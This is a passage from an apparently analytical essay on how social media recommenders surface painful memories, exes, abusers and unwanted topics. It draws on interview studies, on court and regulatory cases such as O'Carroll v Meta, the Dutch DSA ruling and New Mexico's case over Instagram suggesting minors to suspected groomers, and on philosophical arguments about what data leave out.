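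Photos and writing can be part of the periphery too. Anthony Pinter told The Conversation about a participant who was upset by an old picture from a beach holiday with an ex. The ex was not in the picture, so a filter for the ex's name or face would have let it through. Another woman kept seeing posts about her former mother-in-law's daily blog. When she clicked on one, she read about her ex-husband's everyday life and his wedding to his current wife.

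A block that covered the periphery would need a limit, and it is hard to say where. The relatives whom Facebook suggested to the first woman were three links away from her ex-husband, through his girlfriend and the girlfriend's wife. If everyone has 100 contacts, three links reach up to a million people, and hiding all of them would exclude many people she might like to meet.

Pinter and colleagues warn against mass-blocking for a related reason. In their example, a woman and her ex have a mutual friend who is starring in a play, and Facebook has an event page for it. Promoting the play to her because her ex is going would be inappropriate. But if Facebook hides the page, she misses her friend's performance, or hears of it elsewhere and runs into her ex without warning. The researchers suggest showing the time and place first and the guest list only to those who open it. She then wouldn't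 see his name unprepared, and the software wouldn't have to decide whether she should go.

### What it means to unfriend someone

Only four of the 19 participants actively used Unfriend or Block, and seven said they had stayed Facebook friends with their exes. These tools take a few clicks, and participants worried more about what using them would mean than about the effort.

One young man was reluctant to unfriend his ex-girlfriend because he thought they might be friends again in six months, and he did not want to send her a new friend request. A woman felt that unfriending would turn "let's move on" into a final goodbye. Pinter told The Conversation that platforms often alert the ex when someone unblocks or refriends them, which can send an unintended signal. The woman who had seen the wife's relatives on Facebook had a stronger reason to accept these drawbacks. She blocked people for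 her own safety and to shelter her daughter.

The man who had seen the message about the best husband learned during his interview that he could exclude a person from On This Day. He thought he wanted to exclude his ex-wife, but hesitated because they had been married for 13 years and some of the memories were good. He also asked where blocking would stop, since he liked her aunt and uncle.

Smaller measures can also strain relationships. One woman deleted or hid her own photos of a former boyfriend, but others remained on her family's pages. When she removed her name from those pictures, her relatives asked what they had done wrong. A remedy can also depend on the former partner's cooperation. The same woman removed an ex's friends and family at his request and asked him to do the same for her, but he did not. Another participant gave up on settings and asked her family to stop liking her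 ex-husband's pictures.

This makes a continuing friendship an unreliable sign of interest. A user may keep an ex as a contact out of politeness, in the hope of reconciliation or for the sake of family. More elaborate measures of closeness have the same weakness. The sociologist Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity between them, how much they confide in each other and what they do for each other. Pinter and colleagues point out that two former lovers may still score highly on all of these, which reflects how important they have been to each other but not whether either wants to see content about the other.

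Controls that fail can also make people doubt themselves. One woman who considered herself good with technology described seeing a reminder of her ex as her own failure. The researchers worry that people like her will lack the confidence to try better controls if Facebook ever builds them.

### Painful memories that people wanted to see

Pinter and colleagues looked for people who had been upset, whereas Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker (2022), in *Designing for the Bittersweet*, recruited people who had seen a painful subject, whether or not it had upset them. In 2019, Facebook showed a survey invitation to users who had seen a Memory in the past day. The researchers then contacted volunteers whose Memory concerned a common but sensitive life event. They interviewed 20 people aged 21 to 69, most of them within 48 hours of the encounter, and gave each a $75 gift card. Meta employed Konrad and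 helped with recruitment but, according to the paper, took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

The paper lists each participant's life event and reaction. Sorted by event, the reactions look like this:

| Event | Good | Good and bad | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a relative, partner, friend or pet | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Divorce or breakup | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Participant's own life-threatening illness | 0 | 2 | 0 |
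| Relatives' terminal cancer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Estrangement from family | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difficult living situation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All participants | 5 | 14 | 1 |

All five wholly good reactions concerned a death. One came from a woman whose best friend had been murdered about six months earlier. The only wholly bad reaction concerned a difficult living situation from four years earlier. Twenty people are too few to establish a pattern, but their reactions show that a rule hiding every post about a dead person for the first year would take away something some mourners value.

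Jeremy, a stay-at-home father in Louisiana, opened Facebook when he was feeling defeated by problems with his son. At the top of his feed was a Memory, a photograph of his father on a hunting trip. His father had died 18 years earlier, and the photograph brought back the pain of the loss, but it also felt to Jeremy like a sign from his father to keep going. He called his sister, who had received the same Memory. He cried himself to sleep that night looking at the picture, but he rated the experience as good.

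The researchers call such material *bittersweet content*, a word they took from the participants. It is both painful and valued, and the balance changes with time and setting. They treat bitterness and sweetness as two separate scales instead of opposite ends of one. Suppose Jeremy's photograph scores 9 out of 10 for both, and a picture of a car park scores 0 for both. A system that subtracts bitterness from sweetness gives both pictures the same total, 0. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating also reduces the two scales to one.

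The feelings a post evokes can become more positive or more painful over time. Stella, who used to be in constant pain from fibromyalgia, was moved by her old posts about it because she was now so much better. Cass saw a happy holiday picture with her husband, who had since left her life after cheating on her, and it reminded her of what she had lost. Participants generally did not want to see former partners or estranged relatives, because hurt or betrayal had spoiled those memories. The two studies' findings agree on this point, but some participants kept pictures of an ex to show their children one day.

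Lustig and colleagues began by looking for harm, and at first wanted to find ways to detect and remove sensitive content. They gave up that aim because most participants wanted to keep seeing the content.

### How expectation, setting and beliefs changed the reaction

Participants coped better with a painful post when they expected it. Most saw Memories at the top of their feeds, when they had come to see what their friends were doing. One participant, Dana, looked forward each year to a video about her late grandfather, which made her cry. She did not want to see him at other times, because he would not have wanted her to be sad so often.

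Saving such posts for anniversaries would not suit everyone. Mark, whose wife had died by suicide, stayed away from Facebook on the anniversary of her death except to check his messages, partly because of Memories. Other participants knew people who left the site for weeks around such dates. A known date helps people because it gives them warning, so some can prepare for a memory and others can avoid it.

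The time and place also mattered. Cass was usually sadder in the morning, and seeing a picture of her ex-husband while she drank her coffee could spoil her whole day. Susan was at work when she saw a reminder of her late mother, and she could not concentrate afterwards. Beth, the friend of the murdered woman, had depression and anxiety and thought a Memory during a bad episode would be far worse than the one she had welcomed.

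Lustig and colleagues suggest that Facebook try holding sensitive posts back until later in the day. But they also note that some participants disliked such posts at night, and that a meaningful memory can be a good start to the morning. A phone can report the time and its location, but it has no sensor for its owner's state of mind. Software could try to infer this from behaviour, but doing so would reduce the owner's privacy.

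People's reactions also depended on what they believed about the software. Many assumed that Facebook was trying to pick happy memories, so a bittersweet one felt like a cheerful remark from somebody who had misunderstood, even if the display itself was neutral. Lustig and colleagues use the term *affective sense-making* for working out what feeling the system is meant to convey. Others were more forgiving because they thought the software could not have predicted their reaction. Eunice did not blame Facebook for showing her the last picture of her father-in-law with her baby grandson, since nothing in the picture showed that it was the last. Dana, who associated her grandfather with honeybees, asked how anyone could know that an advertisement for honey might upset her.

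Explaining why a post appeared might therefore make some encounters less painful, even if the system still selected the same posts. The interviews support this only indirectly, because the researchers did not show people explanations and compare their reactions.

Interviewees also shared Facebook Memories out of opposite feelings. Scarlett reposted one of her ex-husband because she found it stupid to see him at eight in the morning, and her friends laughed. Hannah shared one about her dead sister because she was in pain and wanted support. Others shared theirs out of joy. If Facebook counted each share as approval, it would show Scarlett more of her ex-husband.

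This sample probably leaves out some of the people whom Memories hurt most. Facebook could invite only people who still used the site and still saw Memories, and those people then had to volunteer to talk about it for an hour. Hannah had a friend who deleted her account and opened a new one after her husband died because she could not bear the constant reminders. The interviews may also have changed participants' reactions. Lustig and colleagues say that some encounters became bittersweet only after people reflected on them, and participants did some of that reflecting during the interviews.

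### Survivors of violence and the Memories settings

The balance looks very different for people who have escaped an abuser. In *Social Media “Ghosts”*, Nicolette Little (2023), who studies media and technology, interviewed 12 survivors of gender-based violence about Facebook Memories. She sought participants from a range of class backgrounds and gender identities. One of them, whom she calls Nyla, logged on to see her former abuser's face and felt that she could not get away from him.

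In Global News' *Social media ‘Memories’ can be painful for survivors of gender-based violence* (2023), Little describes participants who had panic attacks, with sweating and heart palpitations. Some missed work or needed expensive therapy. Several had already blocked or unfriended the man who had abused them and thought they had solved the problem, which made it worse when he reappeared. He could still appear because blocking him stops him from contacting a survivor but doesn't remove old photographs of him from her own collection.

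Some participants protected themselves by leaving their phones at home on Valentine's Day or on anniversaries. Nyla sometimes did not look at hers for days. Avoiding their phones also cut them off from friends and family, whose company can help survivors recover.

Facebook let users exclude particular people and date ranges from their Memories. According to the University of Alberta's *Ghosts in the machine*, Little counted seven steps to reach these settings on a smartphone, starting with an internet search for instructions. The online instructions did not fully match what appeared on the screen. Someone who already knew the way would have needed fewer steps, but ten of the 12 participants, including two who described themselves as media specialists, did not know the settings existed.

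None of the 20 people in Lustig and colleagues' study knew about the settings either, which brings the total to 30 out of 32. The share among all users may be lower, because anyone who had used the settings to exclude a painful person would have been less likely to see a painful Memory and end up in one of these studies. Still, the settings had clearly failed to reach the people who needed them.

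A survivor who found the settings had to think about the abuser to exclude him, and had usually already seen his face. Little proposes a visible thumbs-down button on each picture, which would delete it and teach the software to avoid similar ones. The button would be quicker than the settings, but a survivor would still have the shock of seeing the picture first. Because the button would delete the picture, it would also put off the parents who wanted to keep pictures of an ex for their children. Hiding the picture instead of deleting it would suit both groups.

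Little would prefer Facebook to leave Memories off until a user turns it on. This would protect survivors without Facebook having to know who they are. Eric Meyer similarly proposed that Facebook ask users before showing them a Year in Review.

Little also concludes that a masculinist bias in the design led to these harms. The interviews and the settings test are good evidence that the design served survivors badly, but weaker evidence of why, because Little studied users and menus rather than the decisions of the team that built the menus.

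The Memories feature on Apple's iPhone, which is on by default and sets old pictures to music, raises the same problem with photographs that a person may never have posted anywhere. The University of Alberta (2025) reports that in later interviews by Little and the digital culture researcher Tom Divon, some survivors described seeing about ten pictures of an abusive ex almost in a row. Survivors have often been close to their abusers and so have many pictures of them on their phones, which the software can wrongly treat as a sign of affection.

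### Unwanted topics on TikTok

TikTok users often want to avoid a whole subject, which is a less definite request than excluding one person. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former users between December 2022 and February 2023. They advertised on several social networks and in university chat groups, and asked applicants to describe content they consistently tried to avoid. From the 28 respondents, they chose mainly those who were available first and those whose experiences would help develop the study's emerging ideas.

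The unwanted subjects included weight loss, horror, weddings and sexualised videos, but also stand-up comedy and shopping, so many of the cases were irritating rather than harmful. They are still useful, because someone who cannot get rid of shopping videos may have just as much trouble with videos about an illness.

Several participants traced the problem to a single event. One man's friend had borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and he had seen videos about antibiotics ever since. A woman who was tired of weddings said one search could shape her feed for five weeks. Others blamed videos that had looped while nobody was watching.

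Nine of the 14 participants scrolled past quickly, hoping the software would register their lack of interest. Only two used the "Not Interested" button, which they had found hard to locate. Two used keyword filters. The woman who disliked wedding videos blocked "marriage", "bride", "engaged" and several similar words. Videos with those words disappeared, but others on the same subject appeared under different hashtags. Blocking accounts did little, since each new video could come from a different person. The man shown the antibiotics videos also felt that blocking was unfair to their makers. His wife, who made videos herself, had told him it was not their fault. One participant could not get rid of videos about perfect lifestyles and deleted her account.

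Vera and Ghosh use the term *algorithmic persistence* for cases where users keep receiving unwanted content despite serious efforts to stop it. They acknowledge that 14 interviews cannot establish that the phenomenon is general, and they recommend testing the idea with scripted accounts. They recruited people who had something to avoid, so they would have missed most of those who pressed a button once and never saw the subject again. Only two participants used "Not Interested", so the study also provides very little evidence about whether that button works. One later audit, *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), found that avoiding mental health videos on TikTok for a week greatly reduced but did not eliminate them.

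Persistent recommendations matter more when they concern a person's own trauma. For *Kintsugi-Inspired Design*, Randazzo and Ammari (2025) interviewed 30 trauma survivors about how they rebuilt their sense of identity in online communities. The paper uses the term *grief bubbles* for recommendations that concentrate on the traumatic part of a person's identity. A survivor may value a community of people with similar experiences without wanting every recommendation to be about her trauma. Jasmine Barnett made a similar complaint about breakup videos.

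### Who would gain and lose if platforms hid painful memories

If Facebook had been able to recognise and hide every Memory about a death, a breakup or a serious illness, the ten people in Pinter and colleagues' study who had upsetting encounters in On This Day would have avoided them. Hiding these Memories would also have deprived five of Lustig and colleagues' participants of an experience they called good, and 13 more of one they called partly good. Little's participants would have gained the most, if the software also recognised their abusers.

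A narrower rule that hid only former partners would do better, since nobody in these studies described seeing one as a wholly good experience. But it would not have hidden the empty beach, and Facebook would have to know who the former partners were. Many couples never announce a relationship or its end on the site. The man who had been married for 13 years was also not sure that he wanted such a rule.

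The same person can also want to see one part of a post and be distressed by another. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025) interviewed 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing, recruited through university mailing lists and online groups on subjects such as phobias and post-traumatic stress. A woman they call Aisha had recently had a miscarriage when a friend announced a pregnancy. She could unfollow her friend or put up with months of updates, and she wanted neither. A man recovering from binge eating wanted to see his friends at dinner but not the food on their plates. Hiding the whole post would spare each of them the distressing part but also remove the rest.

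These studies cannot show how many users belong in each group. All 19 participants in one study were upset and one of 20 in another had a wholly bad reaction, but the researchers recruited them in different ways and asked about different events. Even if Lustig and colleagues' 20 participants had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of wholly bad reactions would run from about 0.1 to 25 percent. A low rate could still mean many people. Facebook said in 2018 that over 90 million people used Memories every day, so if it badly upset one in 10,000 of them, that would be over 9,000 people a day.

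Interviews also cannot establish what would have happened without the recommendation. Some of the separated participants might have been just as sad that week without seeing the pictures on Facebook, and some of the survivors in Little's study might have had panic attacks for other reasons. The timing makes the pictures a likely cause of the immediate distress. To measure the pictures' effect on recovery over months, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not see them.

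If Memories stayed off until a user turned it on, Facebook could protect people without first knowing these numbers. But people like Jeremy might never discover a feature that would have comforted them. Facebook could reduce this problem by asking every user once whether they want to see old posts. It would have to ask again from time to time, because a man who says yes while happily married may later be shown his wife's old declarations of love during their divorce.

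## Court and regulatory records

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its email service, Gmail, on 9 February 2010. Without asking users first, it filled the network with their email contacts, so the people each user emailed most often became that user's first connections.

In a post quoted in Geek Feminism's *Who you speak to and where you are* (2010), a blogger who called herself Harriet Jacobs wrote that she used her private Gmail account mainly to email her boyfriend and her mother, and that her third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband. She discovered that a list of people was following her and her comments on Google Reader, a service for reading blogs. A news report, *Critics Say Google Invades Privacy With New Service* (2010), says only that the list "may have included" her ex-husband. Jacobs wrote that she would have to spend days removing followers to stay safe.

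She also mentioned a big drop-off after her first two contacts, which helps explain why he ranked so high. Suppose she had sent 400 emails to her boyfriend, 300 to her mother and 12 to her ex-husband. He would still come third, because a ranking only compares contacts with one another. Google could have excluded him by requiring a minimum number of emails, but that would not have helped a woman who exchanges 200 emails a year with a violent ex-husband about custody of their children.

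The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Google had not adequately told people who joined Buzz that their frequent contacts would become public by default. It also alleged that some users who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway, and that the "Turn Off Buzz" option did not fully remove people from the network. According to the FTC, Google received thousands of complaints, some from people whose contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students or employers. Google settled without admitting the allegations, and no court tested them.

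From 13 February, days after the launch, Buzz suggested people to follow instead of automatically making users follow their frequent contacts. But according to EPIC, a privacy group that complained to the FTC about Buzz, Google still added *followers* automatically, and users had to keep checking the list and blocking people. Jacobs would never have chosen to follow her ex-husband, but the change did not address the danger that he could follow her.

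The Federal Trade Commission's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) describes a settlement that required Google to get users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties in a new way that contradicted the practices it had stated when collecting it. Google also had to run a privacy programme, which independent assessors would check every two years for 20 years.

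The consent rule could have protected Jacobs without anyone at Google knowing about her marriage, as long as her "no" took effect. But the rule applied only to sharing, so Google probably would not have needed her consent to show her ex-husband's name to her alone as a suggested contact, although seeing it might still have frightened her.

Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch accepted the settlement for public comment but had substantial reservations about this rule. He pointed out that Google had promised to seek consent but had never promised that users would have to opt in. He also objected that the rule covered any new sharing for 20 years, important or not. Frequent requests might also weaken the protection, since people who have to approve every small change may stop reading the requests.

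### O'Carroll's objection to targeted advertising

Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner in London, learned in 2017 that she was pregnant. Within weeks, Facebook was showing her advertisements about babies and motherhood, although she had not yet told people in her private life, according to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*. Gillian Brockell had used pregnancy hashtags before she saw such advertisements, but O'Carroll's case never established which data, if any, had revealed her pregnancy. She was about 29, and advertisers may aim baby products at many women of that age, so the timing could have been a coincidence, though the sudden change she describes makes that less likely.

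In 2021 O'Carroll wrote to Meta to object to the use of her personal data for direct marketing, rather than to ask Facebook to make more careful inferences about her. She invoked Article 21(2) of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people an unqualified right to object to such use, so she did not have to prove that the advertisements had harmed her. Meta refused, and she sued in 2022.

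In *O'Carroll v Meta*, Meta argued that its advertisements were not direct marketing because advertisers could aim them only at groups of at least 100 people. A minimum group size makes it harder to single somebody out, but an advertiser can still show pram advertisements to a group of 100 pregnant people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, intervened in the case. Its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) repeats its view that targeted online advertising counts as direct marketing and that companies must give people a clear way to opt out. Cameron Hickey, who investigates social media, ran an advertising experiment on Facebook that helped O'Carroll's side counter a key claim about Meta's system, according to Indicator.

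The two sides settled in March 2025, shortly before the trial. Under the terms reported in Brick Court Chambers' *Meta agrees not to process tech expert's data for direct marketing purposes* (2025), Meta may not use O'Carroll's data for direct marketing, or profile her for that purpose. She kept her account. Meta disagreed with her claims and said no business could be forced to give its services away. The court made no decision on the law, as Computer Weekly's *Meta settles lawsuit over surveillance business model* explains. Other users can therefore cite the ICO's opinion but not a judgment.

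If Brockell had been able to make the same objection, Meta would not have needed to detect her stillbirth or decide whether an advertisement about adoption counts as one about parenting. But she would also have lost the advertisements she liked, and she might still have seen a pram in an advertisement shown to everybody. She would have had to learn of the right and use it while grieving. The right to object to direct marketing also does not cover friend suggestions or old photographs.

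Asking for consent has a different weakness, because the illness or distress that makes a recommendation dangerous to someone may also make them more likely to agree to it. Computer Weekly reports that, in another English case, the High Court found that Sky Betting had acted unlawfully when it collected a problem gambler's data through cookies and profiled him for marketing. His ability to give meaningful consent was "impaired".

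### Choosing a feed under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several versions of its recommender, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version that is not based on profiling. Article 26 bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

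The advertising ban would probably cover advertisements that target a woman because data shows she is pregnant, since pregnancy concerns her health. It would not generally cover advertisements that target people because they have just divorced or lost a parent, since neither event is on the list. The disclosed description of the main parameters covers a system as a whole, so the psychiatrist's snowboarding patient could not have learned from it why Facebook was suggesting a 70-year-old stranger.

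The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, offers a reason to regulate the options people are given instead of waiting for better predictions. A recommender can use only a proxy for a preference, in a form that a computer can process. Whoever runs the system chooses the proxy, and has a reason to favour preferences that bring in sales or advertising revenue. The system also helps to create the preferences it measures, because people respond to what it has already selected for them. On this view, a company could predict clicks perfectly and still serve its users badly. Hildebrandt looks to EU law to change the incentives and the choice architecture, meaning how a service arranges people's options.

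Facebook and Instagram already offered feeds without profiling when the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch national election. But users had trouble finding these feeds, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the feeds without profiling easy to reach and to preserve each Dutch user's choice. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the judge wrote that a choice that does not last defeats the law's purpose of giving users real autonomy. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court also thought that having to choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue".

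Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although about 4 percent of users did not have them until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty for disobeying it to 10 million euros. By then Meta was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case had been urgent. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, had not issued an official interpretation of what Article 27 requires here.

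In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations, affected users' wellbeing. This is not a final decision.

A feed without profiling could have helped Jasmine Barnett, because it would not have used her viewing history to recommend breakup videos. It would have done less for the woman who saw the announcement of her ex-girlfriend's new relationship at the top of her feed. A chronological feed would have placed the two-day-old announcement below newer posts, but she could still have scrolled to it. Turning off profiling might not affect Facebook's Memories, since software can pick a photograph by its date without profiling anyone.

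Fabbri also asks whether people will use these controls. Hardly anyone in the interview studies knew about the settings for Memories, so few of the people who need a lasting choice may still end up using it. But the Dutch order improves on those settings by requiring Meta to put the option where users can see it.

### What an opt-out leaves in other people's data

O'Carroll's objection and the Dutch switch limit what a company does with the data of the person who uses them, but not what it does with the contacts that other people upload. If 40 patients have uploaded their psychiatrist's number, and one shared number is enough for a suggestion, the site can link 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of patients. A patient who withdraws her address book removes the 39 links that involve her and leaves the other 741.

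The psychiatrist could remove every link only if the site let her exclude her number from matching, whoever had uploaded it. The site would have to keep the number, or a coded version of it, to recognise it in new uploads, so opting out would stop this use of her data without erasing the data. She would also have to know that the site was using her number for matching.

O'Carroll's settlement has a similar gap. It stops Meta from profiling her for marketing, but if her mother searched for baby clothes during O'Carroll's pregnancy, advertisements for them could appear on the mother's own account. Her mother might keep seeing them if O'Carroll lost the pregnancy. Jacobs had the same problem with Buzz, where her safety depended on a list she had not made.

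### Minors suggested to suspicious adults on Instagram

Instagram's suggestions of accounts to follow became an issue in American courts because of the people they exposed to other users. Suggesting a teenager's account may be harmless when the recipient is a classmate but dangerous when the recipient is an adult who preys on children. In May 2025, during an antitrust trial against Meta, the FTC presented an internal report from June 2019 titled "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram". The report used the word "groomers" for accounts that the company had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children.

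According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), minors made up 27 percent of the accounts that Instagram suggested to "groomers", compared with 7 percent of those it suggested to adults in general. Instagram suggested about two million minors' accounts to "groomers" in three months. Racket News' *Matching Teens to "Groomers" Was Once Part of This Company's Business* reports, quoting the slides, that 22 percent of the recommendations led to a follow request.

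Bridgette Norring, a campaigner whose son died after taking a counterfeit pill from a dealer he had met through Snapchat, submitted these and other unsealed documents to the US Senate. She calculates in her packet (Norring, 2026, in *Testimony*) that about 440,000 children received such requests, which is 22 percent of two million minors. But the 22 percent is a share of recommendations, not of minors, and Instagram could have recommended the same child many times. The number of children who received requests could therefore be higher or lower.

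The report also considered a case in which Instagram had suggested a minor to an account that behaved like a groomer's, and explained that the "recommendation algorithms worked as intended." The software had suggested accounts similar to those a user already followed. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, later testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls. Predicting more accurately whom groomers wanted to follow would have made the suggestions more dangerous.

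Missing data cannot fully explain the failure either. Meta's researchers could identify suspicious accounts well enough to count what Instagram was suggesting to them, so the company could have used that signal as a filter. The signal was imperfect. Meta told Racket News that some people show worrying signs without breaking any firm rule, which makes it hard to justify banning them. But leaving a suspicious adult out of a teenager's suggestions requires less certainty than closing his account, because he loses very little if the suspicion is wrong.

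Meta called the documents old and out of context. It said that it began restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018, and that in 2021 it introduced technology to identify them, for example because a teenager had blocked them, and keep them from finding teenagers' accounts. A later lawsuit by school districts suggests that this did not end the problem. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* cites a 2022 internal audit in which Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially offending adults to teenagers in a single day. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' filing, and "potentially" may cover many people who had done nothing wrong.

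In 2019 a Meta researcher recommended making younger users' accounts private by default, a remedy that required no judgement about the adults. Norring's documents show that employees estimated the effect on growth in 2020, that one of them called a predicted 2.2 percent loss of daily users "HUGE", and that the company then dropped the planned launch. According to the school districts' filing, Meta estimated that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. An advocate and plaintiffs chose these extracts, but the extracts support Hildebrandt's point about incentives, because the company had an estimate of the benefit to teenagers and gave more weight to growth. Meta introduced a weaker version of the default for new users under 16 in March 2021, and Teen Accounts, which are private by default, in September 2024.

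### A ban based on age

Meta won the antitrust case in November 2025, but that ruling concerned only whether the company held an illegal monopoly. A case brought by New Mexico addressed whether Instagram's recommendations had endangered children. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm.

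The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the 2019 report's figure that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people recommended to groomers. It also quotes an October 2020 message in which an employee blamed People You May Know for 80 percent of "violating adult/minor connections". Judge Biedscheid concluded that, for grooming and sexual extortion, recommended connections between adults and adolescents caused the most significant harm.

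The order forbids Meta from recommending the accounts of users under 18 to adults who are not already connected to them. Adults, including relatives, may still search for a teenager by name. Meta does not have to work out which adults are dangerous, and teenagers do not have to change a setting. Roughly, if the 2019 figures still held, the ban would remove at most 7 percent of the accounts Instagram suggests to adults in general, but 27 percent of those it suggests to suspicious adults.

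The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. A man of 40 who registers as a boy of 15 would escape it. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents and ordered Meta to improve its software for estimating age, but he found that a federal law on children's privacy prevented him from making the company request personal data from children under 13. Meta would therefore still have to infer some users' ages, though age is easier to infer than intent because a document can often confirm it. The ban also does not protect adults such as the Daily Dot writer, whose attacker Facebook suggested to her.

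New Mexico also wanted changes to the ranking algorithms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and wellbeing, ask users more often what they value and measure benefits over longer periods. Biedscheid refused to order any such changes. He found the state's requests vague and impossible to measure objectively, and thought they would probably violate the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It is much easier for a court to check whether Instagram has suggested a 14-year-old to an unconnected adult than whether it has given wellbeing enough weight.

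Meta said it would appeal. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the measures apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta had no deadline for introducing them. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026).

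## Philosophical arguments about what data leave out

Better data might not solve Judge Biedscheid's difficulty with measuring wellbeing. Some philosophers and social scientists think that data, however well collected, leave certain things out because of how data work. Their arguments differ in how much they rule out. Some imply that no system could hold a complete record of a person's situation, but a recommender might prevent much harm with a far less complete one.

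### Why data travel without their context

In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls asking AI researchers how they had measured "good art" for a system meant to make it. They had used Netflix data on hours of engagement. Nguyen objected that the system might learn to make addictive art instead. The researchers said they would use a better measure if anyone could show them a large dataset of it, but Nguyen thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever to exist.

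Nguyen gives every student essay several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade, and argues that the grade is easy to use outside the class because it leaves out whatever a stranger would not understand. In the comments, Nguyen can judge an original essay by its originality and an explanation of Aristotle by its rigour, help a future journalist with style, and refer to things that came up in class. A dean or an employer who has never met the student can understand the grade, and a university can average thousands of grades, which it cannot do with comments.

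Applied to recommender systems, the argument runs as follows:

1. To pool records about many people and let strangers use them, an institution needs entries that mean the same thing wherever they come from.
2. Such entries leave out what only somebody familiar with the people and the setting would understand.
3. That missing knowledge sometimes determines whether a recommendation will hurt somebody.
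4. A recommender that relies on pooled records will therefore sometimes miss what makes a recommendation harmful, even if nobody collected the records in a biased way.

Nguyen argues for the general claims about pooled records but does not discuss friend suggestions or painful photographs. The incidents and interviews connect the claims to those cases.

Biased data collection is a separate problem with a more obvious solution. A university with too few grades from nursing students can collect more. But suppose it has every grade, all from fair teachers. One student got a B for a bold essay full of mistakes, and another got a B for a faultless but dull summary. Their records are identical, so no calculation on the grades can distinguish the two students. The likes on the picture of Eric Meyer's daughter had the same limitation, even if Facebook counted them correctly.

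Institutions sometimes record context. Nguyen's grading form has a blank box for notes, but the averages that reach administrators don't include them. This part of the argument is weaker now that language models can process notes, comments and captions in bulk, although they can't use context that nobody wrote down.

A standard entry can still carry the fact that matters in some cases. A block, for example, means the same thing for every user, and the software can obey it without knowing whether the reason was an assault or boredom. Nguyen describes crude standards that societies keep using, such as the legal limit of 0.08 percent blood alcohol. Some drivers are impaired below the limit and others are not impaired above it, but police use it because anyone with a breathalyser will get about the same result. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), a response published in Issues in Science and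 Technology, agrees with most of Nguyen's essay but holds that society needs some arbitrary lines, even though there are responsible 15-year-olds and immature 45-year-olds. Nguyen would also keep using data, but recommends balancing them with the judgement of people who know the particular case.

Nguyen cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues that explicit rules work well only when circumstances change little. By that standard, a rule suits the problem of suggesting 14-year-olds to strangers but not the problem of recommending breakup videos, as Jasmine Barnett's change of mind shows.

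### Data about one person in one setting

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, replied on his website that the trade-off holds only for data that combine many people and settings. He said that data about one person in one setting can stay nuanced. He also suggested collecting all types of data and looking for patterns instead of sorting people into classes. He added that he was not really disagreeing with Nguyen.

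He is right about some records. Suppose a widow's phone keeps a private log of which old photographs she opens, which she closes at once, and what she writes about them. After a year, the log might show that she likes holiday photographs in the evening and never wants to see those of the hospital. Nobody had to simplify these entries to make them comparable with other people's.

But on the day after her husband's death, when she most needs the log to be useful, it contains no examples of how she reacts to pictures of him as a widow. The software could guess from other widows' reactions, but that would mean pooling data again, with the loss that Nguyen describes. Most recommenders pool data anyway, because they learn from millions of users what a pause or a replay tends to predict. A full record of one person's activity on a site can also lack the fact that matters most, such as Ana's quarrel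 with her business partner. A company could try to record people's phone calls as well, but few people would accept that in exchange for better friend suggestions.

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) criticise the belief that AI can infer everything about a person from any data. Collecting everything and looking for patterns can lead to what they call *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complicated idea to fit data that are easy to get but represent it poorly. They compare this to the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

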